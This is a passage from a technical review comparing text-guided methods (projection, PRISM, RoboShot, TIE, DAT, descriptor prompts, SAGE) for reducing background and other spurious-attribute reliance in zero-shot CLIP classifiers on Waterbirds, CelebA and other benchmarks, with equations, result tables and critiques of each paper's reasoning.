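Step 3 assumes that a spurious attribute lies close to the classes because it is correlated with them. But words such as "duck" or "gull" should be even closer to "waterbird", and projecting them out would remove the class itself. The step can work only if such words are rare or are mixed with background words.

The method did succeed on the two benchmarks. With ViT-L/14, the caption version reached 79.4% on the worst Waterbirds group and the Wikipedia version reached 69.0%. On CelebA, the caption version reached 82.2% and the Wikipedia version 85.1%. Ishizaki and colleagues set the number of words and clusters separately for each dataset and version, and found the results somewhat sensitive to both. The settings ranged from 40 words in two clusters, which gives step 3 only two candidates to choose between, to 200 words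 in seven clusters.

Calibration mattered little here. Without it, the caption version still scored 78.0% on Waterbirds, and its CelebA score rose from 82.2% to 84.2%. Plain projection with mined words did better than calibrated projection with Chuang and colleagues' handwritten prompts, so word choice seems to matter more than calibration.

### Having a language model describe the bias

PRISM needs no images. A language model receives the class prompts and lists attributes that might bias the classifier. It then writes scene descriptions in which the class and the attribute vary independently. Let $t_{a,y}$ be the embedding of a description with attribute $a$ and class $y$. *PRISM* learns a linear map $P$ by gradient descent on a loss that is, up to a constant factor,

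$$\sum_{y,\;a\ne a'}\big(1-\cos(Pt_{a,y},Pt_{a',y})\big)+\sum_{a,\;y\ne y'}\max\big(0,\;\cos(Pt_{a,y},Pt_{a,y'})-m\big).$$

Like the calibration term, the first sum pulls together descriptions of one class in different scenes. The second sum, which has no counterpart in Chuang and colleagues' method, pushes apart descriptions of two classes in the same scene until their cosine similarity is at most $m$. This stops the map from removing the difference between the birds along with the background. Setting $m$ to 0.6 gave the best worst-group accuracy on both benchmarks.

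PRISM applies the map to images as well as text, but multiplying only the class vectors by $P^\top P$ would give the same answers, because the score is $(Pu)\cdot(Pw) = u\cdot(P^\top P w)$.

PRISM-mini, a variant of PRISM, skips the learning and uses the formula for $P_0$ with the language model's list of attributes. For an orthogonal projection, $P^\top P = P$, so PRISM-mini is the same classifier as plain projection with different prompts. The table compares all these methods on ViT-L/14, again with worst-group accuracy first. The first three rows come from Chuang and colleagues.

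| Method | What it needs beforehand | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Class names | 45.3 / 84.4 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
| Projection | Prompts for each value of the attribute | 61.4 / 86.4 (?) | 71.1 / 87.0 |
| Projection with calibration | The same, and pairs that also name the class | 68.8 / 84.5 | 76.1 / 86.2 |
| Ideal words | Prompts for each value, combined with each class | 64.6 / 88.0 | 83.9 / 85.5 |
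| Spurious Subspace Mining, captions | Unlabelled training images and a captioning model | 79.4 / 88.5 | 82.2 / 84.2 |
| Spurious Subspace Mining, Wikipedia | Unlabelled training images and a list of nouns | 69.0 / 91.2 | 85.1 / 85.6 |
| PRISM-mini | A language model that can guess the attribute | 69.5 / 92.6 | 82.6 / 84.4 |
| PRISM | The same, and scene descriptions | 84.2 / 93.6 | 84.0 / 86.9 |

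*PRISM* and Chuang et al. started from different zero-shot baselines on Waterbirds, so small differences between rows mean little. PRISM and the caption version of Spurious Subspace Mining scored far enough above 67% that a better threshold alone probably can't explain their results. With ResNet-50, however, PRISM reached 70.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 74.0% for calibrated projection. PRISM-mini scored 70.3% on CelebA with this encoder, 5.5 points below the unmodified model.

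*SegDebias* also tested BendVLM, which computes a separate projection for each input and equalises similarity to reference images. With ViT-L/14, BendVLM reached 64.3% on Waterbirds and 70.9% on CelebA, both lower than the results for a single calibrated projection.

### Incomplete and inaccurate descriptions

A projection removes only the directions spanned by its prompts' embeddings. If two spurious directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58 and the prompts describe only the first, the projection leaves the part of the second that is perpendicular to the first. That part has $\sqrt{1-0.58^2}$, or 81%, of the second direction's original length.

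Removing a background feature described in vague terms can be worse than making no correction. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* removed one background vector per image, chosen using the dataset's label for the true background. With the broad prompts "a photo of land" and "a photo of waterbody", a ViT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 35.67% to 17.45%. With prompts for the specific scene, such as an ocean or a bamboo forest, it rose to 46.57%. A ResNet's accuracy fell from 36.14% to 26.64% with the broad prompts and rose to 44.24% with the specific ones. Knowing the true background therefore doesn't guarantee that the text embedding of its name gives the right direction to remove.

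PRISM's accuracy depends on the language model in a similar way. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 was 84.0% with descriptions from GPT-4o, 77.9% with o1, 68.3% with a small DeepSeek R1 model and 58.9% with a Llama model. The last two are below zero-shot CLIP's 72.8%, so a user with no group labels to check the result could make the classifier worse without noticing.

*PRISM* assumes that text and images share the same biases, and tests this by having CLIP classify sentences about birds in various places. CLIP's accuracy was 33.1% and 41.9% on the two groups with mismatched backgrounds, and at least 96.8% on the matched groups. On images of the same two mismatched groups, its accuracy was 87.6% and 38.3%. CLIP therefore classifies one of these groups poorly in text but well in images, so a correction fitted to sentences may address an error that the image classifier rarely makes.

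In October 2026, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues ran a harder test in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*. They used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of cars with two spurious attributes, the background and a nearby object. A language model can guess from class names that certain cars go with certain backgrounds, but the nearby object depends on how the dataset's makers composed the pictures, so general knowledge is little help in guessing it.

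| Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars | Class prompts | Trained linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.00% | 38.71% |
| PRISM, language model's description | 1.61% | 3.23% |
| PRISM, correct description | 30.65% | 17.74% |
| PRISM-mini, language model's description | 6.45% | 11.29% |
| PRISM-mini, correct description | 9.68% | 20.97% |

The description clearly matters, since naming both attributes correctly raised PRISM's accuracy with class prompts from 1.61% to 30.65%. But with a trained linear layer, every version did worse than no correction. The percentages are consistent with groups of 62 pictures, so the drop from 38.71% to 20.97% would be a difference of 11 pictures. The drop to 3.23% is too large to be explained by chance.

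Mertia and colleagues suggest that the two attributes interfere with each other because their text directions overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. This can't be the whole explanation for PRISM-mini, because its formula removes everything the prompts span, however much their directions overlap, and the correct description covers both attributes.

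More likely, the text directions match the image features poorly and contain some information about the class. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* deliberately removes class directions to make a probe rely more on the spurious attribute. Removing a background description that overlaps with the class would have the same effect by accident. The change in overall accuracy also supports this explanation. With the correct description, PRISM-mini lowered it from 81.18% to 76.61%, so the projection removed something the linear layer was using to tell the cars apart.

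## Shifting or rescaling image embeddings with text guidance

Projection edits only the class vectors, but three other methods use text to change the image embeddings or the scores computed from them. RoboShot removes some concepts from each image embedding and boosts others. Text-guided translation shifts each embedding by an amount that depends on the image's background. Density-Aware Translation rescales each similarity score according to how well the image fits among reference images from each group.

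### RoboShot

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, ask a language model for the spurious differences between the classes and for the true visual differences. For Waterbirds, the first answer might be "water background" and "land background", and the second "short beak" and "long beak". RoboShot then works as follows:

1. Embed the two phrases in each pair, subtract one embedding from the other, and scale the result to length one.
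2. Convert the harmful differences into a set of perpendicular vectors, and do the same for the helpful ones.
3. For each harmful vector $v$, replace the image embedding $x$ with $x - (x\cdot v)v$. This step, called vector rejection, removes the component along $v$.
4. For each helpful vector $u$, replace $x$ with $x + (x\cdot u)u$, which doubles the component along $u$.
5. Classify the result with the usual class vectors.

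All these steps are linear, apart from a rescaling that doesn't change the predicted class. If $V$ and $U$ hold the harmful and helpful vectors as columns, multiplying the class vectors by $(I-VV^\top)(I+UU^\top)$ would give the same predictions, so RoboShot is equivalent to editing the text embeddings, although it operates on images. Its first half is a projection like Chuang and colleagues', except that it removes only the difference between the land and water prompts and keeps what they share.

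The theory treats every embedding as a sum of perpendicular concepts, some harmful, some helpful and some neutral. In Adila and colleagues' example, a landbird on water has the embedding $0.7\,z_{\text{water}} + 0.3\,z_{\text{landbird}}$. The landbird class vector is $0.4\,z_{\text{land}} + 0.6\,z_{\text{landbird}}$, where $z_{\text{land}} = -z_{\text{water}}$, and the waterbird class vector is its negative. The classifier is correct only if 0.6 times the image's landbird component exceeds 0.4 times its water component. Here the products are 0.18 and 0.28, so it predicts "waterbird".

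If the harmful vector is slightly wrong and points along $0.9\,z_{\text{water}} + 0.1\,z_{\text{landbird}}$, rejection leaves $-0.02\,z_{\text{water}} + 0.22\,z_{\text{landbird}}$, which is enough to correct the answer. Boosting then raises the landbird component to 0.43.

Adila and colleagues also bound the average effect of such errors. Let $\gamma$ be a harmful vector's coefficient on the intended concept, $k$ the number of concepts, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the vector's other coefficients. With a single harmful vector and no boosting, the share of the harmful component that remains is at most

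$$\frac{(k-1)\sigma^2}{\gamma^2+(k-1)\sigma^2}.$$

Boosting multiplies a helpful component by at least $1+\gamma^2/(\gamma^2+(k-1)\sigma^2)$, which is 2 when there is no noise. In a simulation with three concepts, Adila and colleagues confirmed that RoboShot works well with noise of up to 10–20% of the signal. At the top of that range ($k=3$, $\gamma=1$, $\sigma=0.2$), at most 7% of the harmful component remains. The simulation is weak evidence about CLIP, though, because ViT-L/14 embeddings have 768 dimensions, and with 768 concepts up to 97% could remain at the same noise level.

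The bounds also assume that the errors average out to zero. Spurious correlations are likely to violate this assumption, because background phrases may be consistently associated with one kind of bird. The same problem affects projection.

In Adila and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.9% to 54.4% with ViT-B/32 and from 27.3% to 45.2% with ViT-L/14. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 points with ViT-B/32 but fell by 8.8 points with ViT-L/14. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about 8 points with both encoders. Most of the gain came from rejection. Boosting alone raised worst-group accuracy by at most 2.5 points on Waterbirds and lowered it by more than a point on CelebA.

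Worst-group accuracy depended on the quality of the descriptions. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, it was 54.4% using ChatGPT's descriptions and between 32.4% and 39.9% using those from Flan-T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA. On CelebA, Flan-T5's descriptions lowered it from 72.7% to 68.2%.

RoboShot also failed on Waterbirds with ALIGN, another image-text model. Worst-group accuracy fell from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%. Adila and colleagues found that the harmful and helpful vectors were hard to tell apart in ALIGN's text embeddings. Boosting without rejection raised worst-group accuracy to 56.4%, which suggests that rejection removed useful information.

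### Text-guided translation

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, object that projection distorts the distribution of the image embeddings. Their method, TIE, moves all pictures with the same background by the same amount, so the differences between those pictures stay intact. If $v_a$ is the text embedding of background $a$, scaled to length one, and $h$ is the embedding of a picture with that background, the new embedding is

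$$h - \lambda_a v_a, \qquad \lambda_a = \mathbb{E}[h\cdot v_a \mid a].$$

The shift $\lambda_a$ is the average component along $v_a$ among pictures with background $a$, so that average is zero after the shift. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, who proposed the third method, report that TIE's public code computes $\lambda_a$ on the benchmark's training images.

With two classes, the effect on the score is simple:

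$$(h-\lambda_a v_a)\cdot(w_{\text{water}}-w_{\text{land}}) = h\cdot(w_{\text{water}}-w_{\text{land}}) - \lambda_a\, v_a\cdot(w_{\text{water}}-w_{\text{land}}).$$

The last term is the same for every picture with background $a$, so TIE amounts to using a separate decision threshold for each background. In Chuang and colleagues' text similarities, the waterbird vector is 0.10 less similar to the land prompt than the landbird vector is, and 0.04 more similar to the water prompt. If $\lambda_a$ is 0.25 for both backgrounds, an invented but plausible value, every land picture's score rises by 0.025 and every water picture's score falls by 0.01. The score of the first section's gull in front of a forest rises from −0.01 to 0.015, so the classifier now labels it a waterbird.

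Lu and colleagues derive their shift from a model in which the background, the bird and the noise occupy separate axes with normally distributed values. The shift that maximises the sum of the group accuracies places the midpoint between the two bird classes' average scores at zero for each background. They conclude that the best direction is the opposite of the spurious feature. However, their proof fixes only the shift's inner product with the class vector, so a shift in any other direction with the same inner product would give identical predictions.

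The same model shows when translation should beat projection. Let the background prompt point along $(1,\alpha)$, where the first axis is the background and the second the bird, and let the class vector be $(1,\beta)$. An accurate background prompt has $\alpha=0$. With all variances equal to one, balanced classes and $\alpha<\beta$, worst-group accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\right)\ \text{for projection},\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta-\alpha(\beta-\alpha)/(1+\alpha^2)}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}\right)\ \text{for translation}.$$

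For $\beta=2$, the classifier scores 67% without correction. Projection gives 84%, 67% and 50% at $\alpha=0$, 0.5 and 1, while translation gives 81%, 73% and 75%. Projection is better with an accurate prompt but deteriorates quickly as the prompt becomes less accurate, because it then removes part of each picture's evidence about the bird. Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although their printed formulas contain algebraic slips and give somewhat different values. They also compared TIE with RoboShot on Waterbirds using 36 combinations of background words, and TIE did much better.

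The ideal shift gives both classes equal weight, which requires class labels. Lu and colleagues use the plain average instead because they found no significant difference between the two birds' components along $v_a$ ($p=0.78$ for ViT-B and 0.40 for ViT-L). This does not prove that the components are equal, but varying the size of the shift also showed that their estimate was close to the best value for both encoders.

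#### Guessing the background

TIE needs the true background of every test picture. A variant, TIE*, infers the background by choosing the background prompt most similar to the picture. If it chooses the wrong prompt, it applies the wrong threshold. For example, if TIE* classified the forest behind the gull as water, the score would fall from −0.01 to −0.02 and the gull would still be misclassified.

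On Waterbirds, guessing lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 61.6% with ViT-L/14 and from 71.4% to 61.2% with ViT-B/32. With ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 34.1%, slightly below the unmodified classifier's 35.4%. On CelebA, guessing lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points, probably because CLIP recognises sex in portraits more reliably than it recognises the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

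TIE* scored higher with more specific prompts. With ViT-L/14 and otherwise identical wording, it scored 54.0% using "fluid" and "ground", 61.6% using "water" and "land", and 65.3% using averages over narrower terms such as "lake" and "farmland". Lu and colleagues also replaced the prompts with a small network trained on labelled examples to recognise backgrounds. With 1,000 labelled pictures, ViT-B/32 came close to the result with true labels.

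### Density-Aware Translation

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the third method, DAT. It builds on work by Levi and Gilboa, who described CLIP's embeddings as lying on an ellipsoidal shell. Common concepts lie near the average embedding and rare ones further out. The embeddings also vary more in some directions than in others, which cosine similarity ignores.

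To make this precise, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues model a group with a Kent distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere with oval contours. Its log-density is

$$\log p(z)=\kappa\,\gamma_1\cdot z+\beta\big[(\gamma_2\cdot z)^2-(\gamma_3\cdot z)^2\big]+\text{constant},$$

where $\gamma_1$ is the group's central direction, $\kappa$ measures how tightly the group clusters around it, and $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ are the long and short axes of the oval. In this formula, $\beta$ measures how elongated the oval is. Take two pictures with equal cosine similarity to $\gamma_1$, one displaced by 0.3 along the long axis and the other by 0.3 along the short axis. With $\beta=10$, their log-densities differ by $2\cdot 10\cdot 0.3^2=1.8$, so the first picture is six times as typical of the group.

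DAT estimates how typical a picture is by comparing it with reference images:

1. Choose the same number of reference pictures from each group, 56 on Waterbirds and 128 on CelebA. The selection favours pictures whose average matches the group's mean embedding.
2. For a test picture $z$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each group's reference set, with $k=10$ on both benchmarks.
3. Divide the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th neighbour by the same distance for each of those neighbours, and average the ratios. A result $D$ above 1 means that $z$ lies in a sparser region than its neighbours.
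4. Divide the picture's similarity to the group's prompt, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", by $D^\lambda$.
5. For each class, average the corrected group scores together with the similarity to the plain class prompt. Choose the class with the highest score, counting both the group scores and these averages.

The Waterbirds reference set comes from the training data and includes all 56 waterbirds on land. Equal group sizes matter because a larger group would tend to have closer neighbours. A variant, DAT*, infers the backgrounds of the reference pictures from text prompts but still needs their class labels. Unlike TIE, neither version needs background labels for the test pictures.

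On Waterbirds, $\lambda$ is 10, so the density term has a large effect. If two groups have similarities of 0.26 and 0.25, a 0.4% difference in $D$ is enough to reverse their order. Most answers therefore probably depend mainly on the reference pictures. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' prompt experiments support this. Averaging several phrasings of each group prompt changed DAT's worst-group accuracy by at most 0.3 points with any encoder. A useful control would be a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the same 224 labelled pictures and no text.

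The theoretical argument assumes that $\log D$ equals $-\log p$ for the group, up to scaling, a shared constant and a bounded error. The DAT score then combines similarity with log-density, as an ideal classifier would if the density term dominated. But $D$ compares an image's density with that of its neighbours, so it is about 1 in the middle of both a tightly clustered group and a widely spread one, although their densities differ. Plain distance to the $k$-th neighbour estimates density more directly, yet it did worse with ViT-B/32, reaching 71.5% at best compared with 75.1%.

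One of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' measurements also conflicts with their explanation. With ViT-L/14, waterbirds on land had higher values of $D$ relative to their own group than relative to landbirds on water, so dividing by $D^\lambda$ penalises the correct group more in this comparison. DAT's gains must come from other comparisons, perhaps those with landbirds on land.

### Accuracy with the same encoders

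The tables list worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. The DAT rows come from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, and the other rows come from Lu and colleagues.

| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 41.4 / 68.5 | 31.9 / 83.7 | 35.4 / 80.6 |
| Calibrated projection | 55.0 / 69.2 | 58.6 / 86.3 | 64.8 / 84.5 |
| RoboShot | 54.4 / 71.9 | 45.2 / 64.4 | 26.6 / 69.1 |
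| TIE, true backgrounds | 71.4 / 79.8 | 78.8 / 84.1 | 53.0 / 83.6 |
| TIE*, guessed backgrounds | 61.2 / 76.9 | 61.6 / 79.0 | 34.1 / 81.2 |
| DAT | 75.1 / 80.4 | 83.3 / 89.6 | 75.1 / 83.8 |
| DAT* | 64.0 / 82.3 | 79.8 / 87.9 | 63.7 / 82.7 |

| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 78.9 / 84.3 | 73.4 / 81.2 | 69.7 / 81.6 |
| Calibrated projection | 77.9 / 82.3 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 69.1 / 76.5 |
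| RoboShot | 80.5 / 84.8 | 82.6 / 85.5 | 74.0 / 80.9 |
| TIE, true sex labels | 82.6 / 85.1 | 84.6 / 86.2 | 75.3 / 81.7 |
| TIE*, guessed sex | 82.6 / 85.1 | 82.0 / 84.3 | 75.3 / 81.7 |
| DAT | 78.5 / 87.1 | 84.9 / 86.5 | 80.8 / 87.1 |
| DAT* | 78.5 / 87.1 | 84.9 / 86.5 | 78.5 / 88.3 |

(Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list RoboShot at 69.60% and 96.05% for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The gap they print, 42.45 points, fits Lu and colleagues' 26.61% and 69.06% instead, so they probably transposed some digits.)

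The size of RoboShot's improvement depends on the baseline. Adila and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both report 54.4% for RoboShot with ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, but their zero-shot figures are 27.9% and 41.4% respectively, so the gain is 26.5 points in the first paper and 13 in the second.

DAT leads on Waterbirds, but it uses labelled pictures from every group. DFR with true group labels is a fairer comparison. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, it scored 6 points higher than DAT with ViT-L/14 and 2 points lower with ResNet-50. DAT is robust to errors in its reference set. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues corrupted 15% of the group assignments, worst-group accuracy changed by less than a point with all three encoders.

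They also tested a much simpler correction, subtracting the average embedding from every image embedding. With two classes, this mostly moves a single threshold for all images. It raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 53.7% for ViT-L/14 and from 35.4% to 45.8% for ResNet-50, although average accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points. Much of the larger gains with ViT-L/14 may therefore have little to do with backgrounds.

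On CelebA, the methods perform similarly with ViT-L/14, and DAT does not improve worst-group accuracy with ViT-B/32. DAT's worst-group accuracies of 78.53% and 80.79% match 139 and 143 correct answers out of 177. The worst group is therefore probably blond men, apparently with three of the usual 180 test pictures missing. With ViT-B/32, the four-point difference between TIE and DAT amounts to seven pictures in this group.

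#### Medical and satellite images

On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only with benign lesions, TIE raised the worst-group accuracy of a biomedical CLIP model from 42.2% to 65.9%. When TIE used guesses about which images contained patches, worst-group accuracy was 61.1%. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points in both cases.

RoboShot raised the worst-group accuracy of a biomedical CLIP model on chest X-rays from 28.9% to 41.6%. On another set of chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, the unmodified model scored 44.8%, TIE 52.2%, DAT 65.2% and DAT* 72.4%. The COVID-19 figures are consistent with groups of only 23 and 29 images, so TIE and DAT may differ by just three images. Guessed labels also gave a better score than true ones, which suggests that chance plays a large part.

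On FMoW, a satellite image dataset with 62 classes, TIE improved worst-group accuracy only from 18.1% to 20.2%, while DAT reached 27.8%. With guessed regions, DAT* dropped to 18.6%. RoboShot scored 10.9%.

### Single directions and the match between text and images

If a background only added one fixed vector to the image embedding, it would move the scores of both kinds of bird equally, so the distance between their average scores would be the same on land and on water. A rough estimate from Yang and colleagues' group accuracies, using the earlier bell-curve assumption, puts this distance at 2.0 standard deviations on land and 1.4 on water for their ViT, and at 1.7 and 1.2 for their ResNet. Both encoders separate the birds less well on water, so the background does more than shift the scores. It might, for example, hide part of the bird's outline or make the scores more variable.

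A shift cannot restore this lost separation. Under the same assumption, using the best threshold for each background would give a worst-group accuracy of about 76% with the ViT and 73% with the ResNet. TIE's 78.8% with ViT-L/14 is close to the estimate, but its 53.0% with ResNet-50 is 20 points below it.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the background directions in text and images match poorly for ResNet-50, but they do not measure the angle between them. The shortfall shows only that the text produced the wrong shift in the scores. Even a poorly aligned vector could produce the right shift if it were scaled correctly for each background. A direct test would compare the difference between the water and land prompt embeddings with the difference between the average image embeddings of the same bird on water and on land.

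Adila and colleagues measured the match more directly by comparing text embeddings for several colours and shapes with about 100 web images of each. Averaging the embeddings of many related words raised the similarity only slightly, from 0.213 to 0.229 for blue and from 0.237 to 0.241 for green. But using averaged embeddings for land and water raised RoboShot's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 31.5% to 55.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.8%. A single word's embedding can evidently be a poor guide to the feature that needs removing, even when its similarity to matching images looks normal.

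## Prompt experiments: whether class descriptions make CLIP use the intended features

Projection and translation use text to remove an unwanted feature. Text can also describe the features that CLIP should use instead. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, proposed a method that works as follows:

1. Ask GPT-3, a language model, which visible features help to recognise a class in a photo. For a hen, it might list a beak and feathers.
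2. Combine each feature with the class name, as in "hen which has a beak", and embed the result.
3. Score the class by the picture's average similarity to these texts, and choose the class with the highest score.

If $t_{c,d}$ is the embedding of class $c$ with descriptor $d$, and $D_c$ is the class's list of descriptors, the score is

$$s(c,u)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c}u\cdot t_{c,d}=u\cdot\bar t_c,$$

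where $\bar t_c$ is the average of the embeddings. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.0% with ViT-B/32 and from 71.6% to 75.0% with ViT-L/14.

The formula doesn't guarantee that CLIP's decisions rest on the descriptors. Menon and Vondrick claim that they do, so a user can tell that the classifier recognised a tiger by its stripes rather than its tail. But the method is still an ordinary zero-shot classifier with different class vectors, and every text still contains the class name. A high similarity to "hen which has a beak" could come from the beak, the word "hen" or a farmyard in the background.

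Most of the gain also depends on using the bare class name as the baseline. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Waffling around for Performance* that the prompt "A photo of a {class}." already reached 62.0% on ImageNet with ViT-B/32. This prompt therefore accounts for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points gained.

### Random words in place of descriptors

Roth and colleagues tested whether the remaining gain depends on what the descriptors mean. In one control, they attached the same random set of GPT-3's descriptors to every class. In another, called WaffleCLIP, they attached random words ("foot loud") and character strings, 30 per class. The table gives accuracy with ViT-B/32.

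| Text added to the default sentence | Average of eight datasets | ImageNet | EuroSAT (satellite images) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 62.0% | 40.8% | 43.2% |
| The class's own descriptors | 58.6% | 63.1% | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| The same random descriptors for every class | 58.2% | 62.9% | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% | 63.3% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

On average, random text did as well as real descriptors. Real descriptors did slightly better with the other two encoders, by 0.2 points with ViT-L/14 and 0.6 points with ResNet-50.

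Averaging can explain why adding nonsense text helps. Suppose each text embedding is $w_c+e_{c,k}$, where $w_c$ represents the class and $e_{c,k}$ is an error that depends on the wording. If the errors are independent, averaging over $K$ wordings divides their variance by $K$. Meaningless text can therefore help as long as it shifts each class's embedding differently, because a vector added equally to all classes would cancel out when the classifier compares them.

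Real descriptors can also change the answer for a reason unrelated to their meaning. The squared length of $\bar t_c$ equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts for class $c$, including each text paired with itself. If this average is 0.90 for one class and 0.81 for another, the vectors' lengths are about 0.95 and 0.90. A picture with a cosine similarity of 0.27 to both vectors then scores 0.256 for the first class and 0.243 for the second, so the class with the more varied descriptors scores lower.

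WaffleCLIP therefore shows that a gain in accuracy is not evidence that CLIP uses the described features. CLIP may still use them, since two changes can raise accuracy equally for different reasons. On textures, a class's own descriptors did slightly better than either control. Text that clarifies the class name helped more. With prompts such as "A photo of a food: a waffle.", accuracy averaged 59.0% over the eight datasets and rose from 40.8% to 48.9% on EuroSAT.

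Menon and Vondrick also found direct signs that descriptors affect the scores. They added pictures of Wordle, a game that became popular after CLIP was trained, to 50,000 ImageNet pictures. A search using the game's name returned none of them in the top ten results, while a search using descriptors returned them all. Random words would be unlikely to do this. Descriptors also had some effect when added to a familiar class name. A search for "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" returned two Chow Chows, a dog breed with similar fur. CLIP can evidently use a description when the name is uninformative, but the Wordle search doesn't show how much a description matters when the name is informative.

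A stronger test would swap the descriptors of waterbirds and landbirds. If accuracy fell below the level reached with random words, the descriptors' meaning must affect the answers. To show that correct descriptors reduce reliance on the background, a study would also need to measure how often CLIP answers "waterbird" in each of the four Waterbirds groups. The difference in this rate between land and water backgrounds should shrink. This might not happen even if CLIP uses the descriptors, because it may have learned a phrase such as "webbed feet" from captions of ducks on ponds and so associate it with water.

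Menon and Vondrick edited descriptors to correct a bias. GPT-3 described weddings in Western terms, such as a groom in a tuxedo, so they added versions of the list with other clothing, such as a dashiki or a kimono. The classifier predicted "wedding" if any version scored higher than the other classes. Accuracy improved on wedding pictures from several cultures. However, every extra version gives "wedding" another chance to outscore the other classes, and a test set that contains only weddings can't show how often other images are mislabelled as weddings. Versions with irrelevant clothing would have been a useful control.

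### Averaging templates and choosing between them

Averaging prompts removes errors that are specific to one wording, but it keeps whatever the wordings have in common. If every prompt for "waterbird" has a component along the water direction, so does their average. Average accuracy can then improve while accuracy on the rare groups gets worse.

Ye, Wang and colleagues tested 80 prompt templates with five encoders in *Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration*. On Waterbirds, averaging all 80 instead of using one chosen at random raised average accuracy from 87.8% to 89.7% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 40.1% to 36.2%. Worst-group accuracy clearly improved only with ResNet-50.

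Their own method, SAGE, chooses a template separately for each picture. (It has no connection with the method of the same name that adds synthetic training images.) For template $j$, let $w_i^j$ be the vector of class $i$. SAGE computes the separation

$$\sigma_j=\max_i\, u\cdot w_i^j-\min_i\, u\cdot w_i^j,$$

and classifies the picture with the template that has the largest $\sigma_j$. It needs no training images, and nobody has to name the spurious attribute.

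The table gives worst-group accuracy. The first four columns are for Waterbirds and the last three for CelebA. AltCLIP is another image-text model.

| Encoder | Zero-shot | Random template | All 80 | SAGE | Zero-shot | Random template | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 45.8% | 48.4% | 41.3% | 75.2% | 68.1% | 77.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 34.2% | 23.5% | 46.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 76.0% |
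| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% | 47.8% | 74.0% | 80.4% | 83.9% |
| ALIGN | 50.0% | 46.6% | 46.1% | 47.0% | 78.2% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| AltCLIP | 37.2% | 34.1% | 29.6% | 42.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

SAGE beat a random template on CelebA with every encoder, by 3 to 9 points. On Waterbirds, it gained 8 to 12 points with the two CLIP transformers and AltCLIP, made almost no difference with ALIGN, and lost 4.5 points with ResNet-50. SAGE's improvement over the zero-shot baseline is larger for the CLIP transformers, but a random template also beat that baseline by 7 and 12 points.

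The theory behind SAGE has a gap. Ye and colleagues argue that a biased template gives the two classes similar scores, so a large separation indicates a less biased one. But their proof that bias causes errors assumes that the correct class has a probability near zero, which implies a large separation in favour of the wrong class. With two classes, $\sigma_j$ is the absolute difference between their scores, so it does not depend on which class is ahead. Suppose one template puts "waterbird" ahead by 0.01 for a gull in front of a forest and another puts "landbird" ahead by 0.03. SAGE would use the second template and misclassify the gull as a landbird.

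A simpler explanation for the gains is a change of threshold. Let $m$ be a picture's "waterbird" score minus its "landbird" score, and suppose that template $j$ only adds a constant $b_j$ to this difference. The template with the largest separation must then be the one with the highest or the lowest constant. SAGE answers "waterbird" exactly when

$$m+\frac{b_{\max}+b_{\min}}{2}>0,$$

so it is equivalent to one fixed threshold for all pictures. Real templates also change how the pictures rank, but the results fit this account quite well. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, a better threshold could add about 33 points for ViT-L/14 and only 7 for ResNet-50. SAGE added 20 and 0.3.

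Ye and colleagues report a positive correlation on CelebA between a template's separation and its worst-group accuracy, for all five encoders. This supports the selection rule on that dataset, but it doesn't show that classifiers with the better templates rely less on sex, since a better threshold could produce the same correlation.

### Prompts that name the spurious attribute

A user who knows the spurious attribute can name it in the prompts. Zhang and Ré tried group-informed prompts such as "a waterbird on a land background", the kind that did poorly in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) and *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) later tested similar prompts. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after the prompt change.

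| Source | Encoder | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 36.6% → 55.9% | 74.0% → 70.8% |
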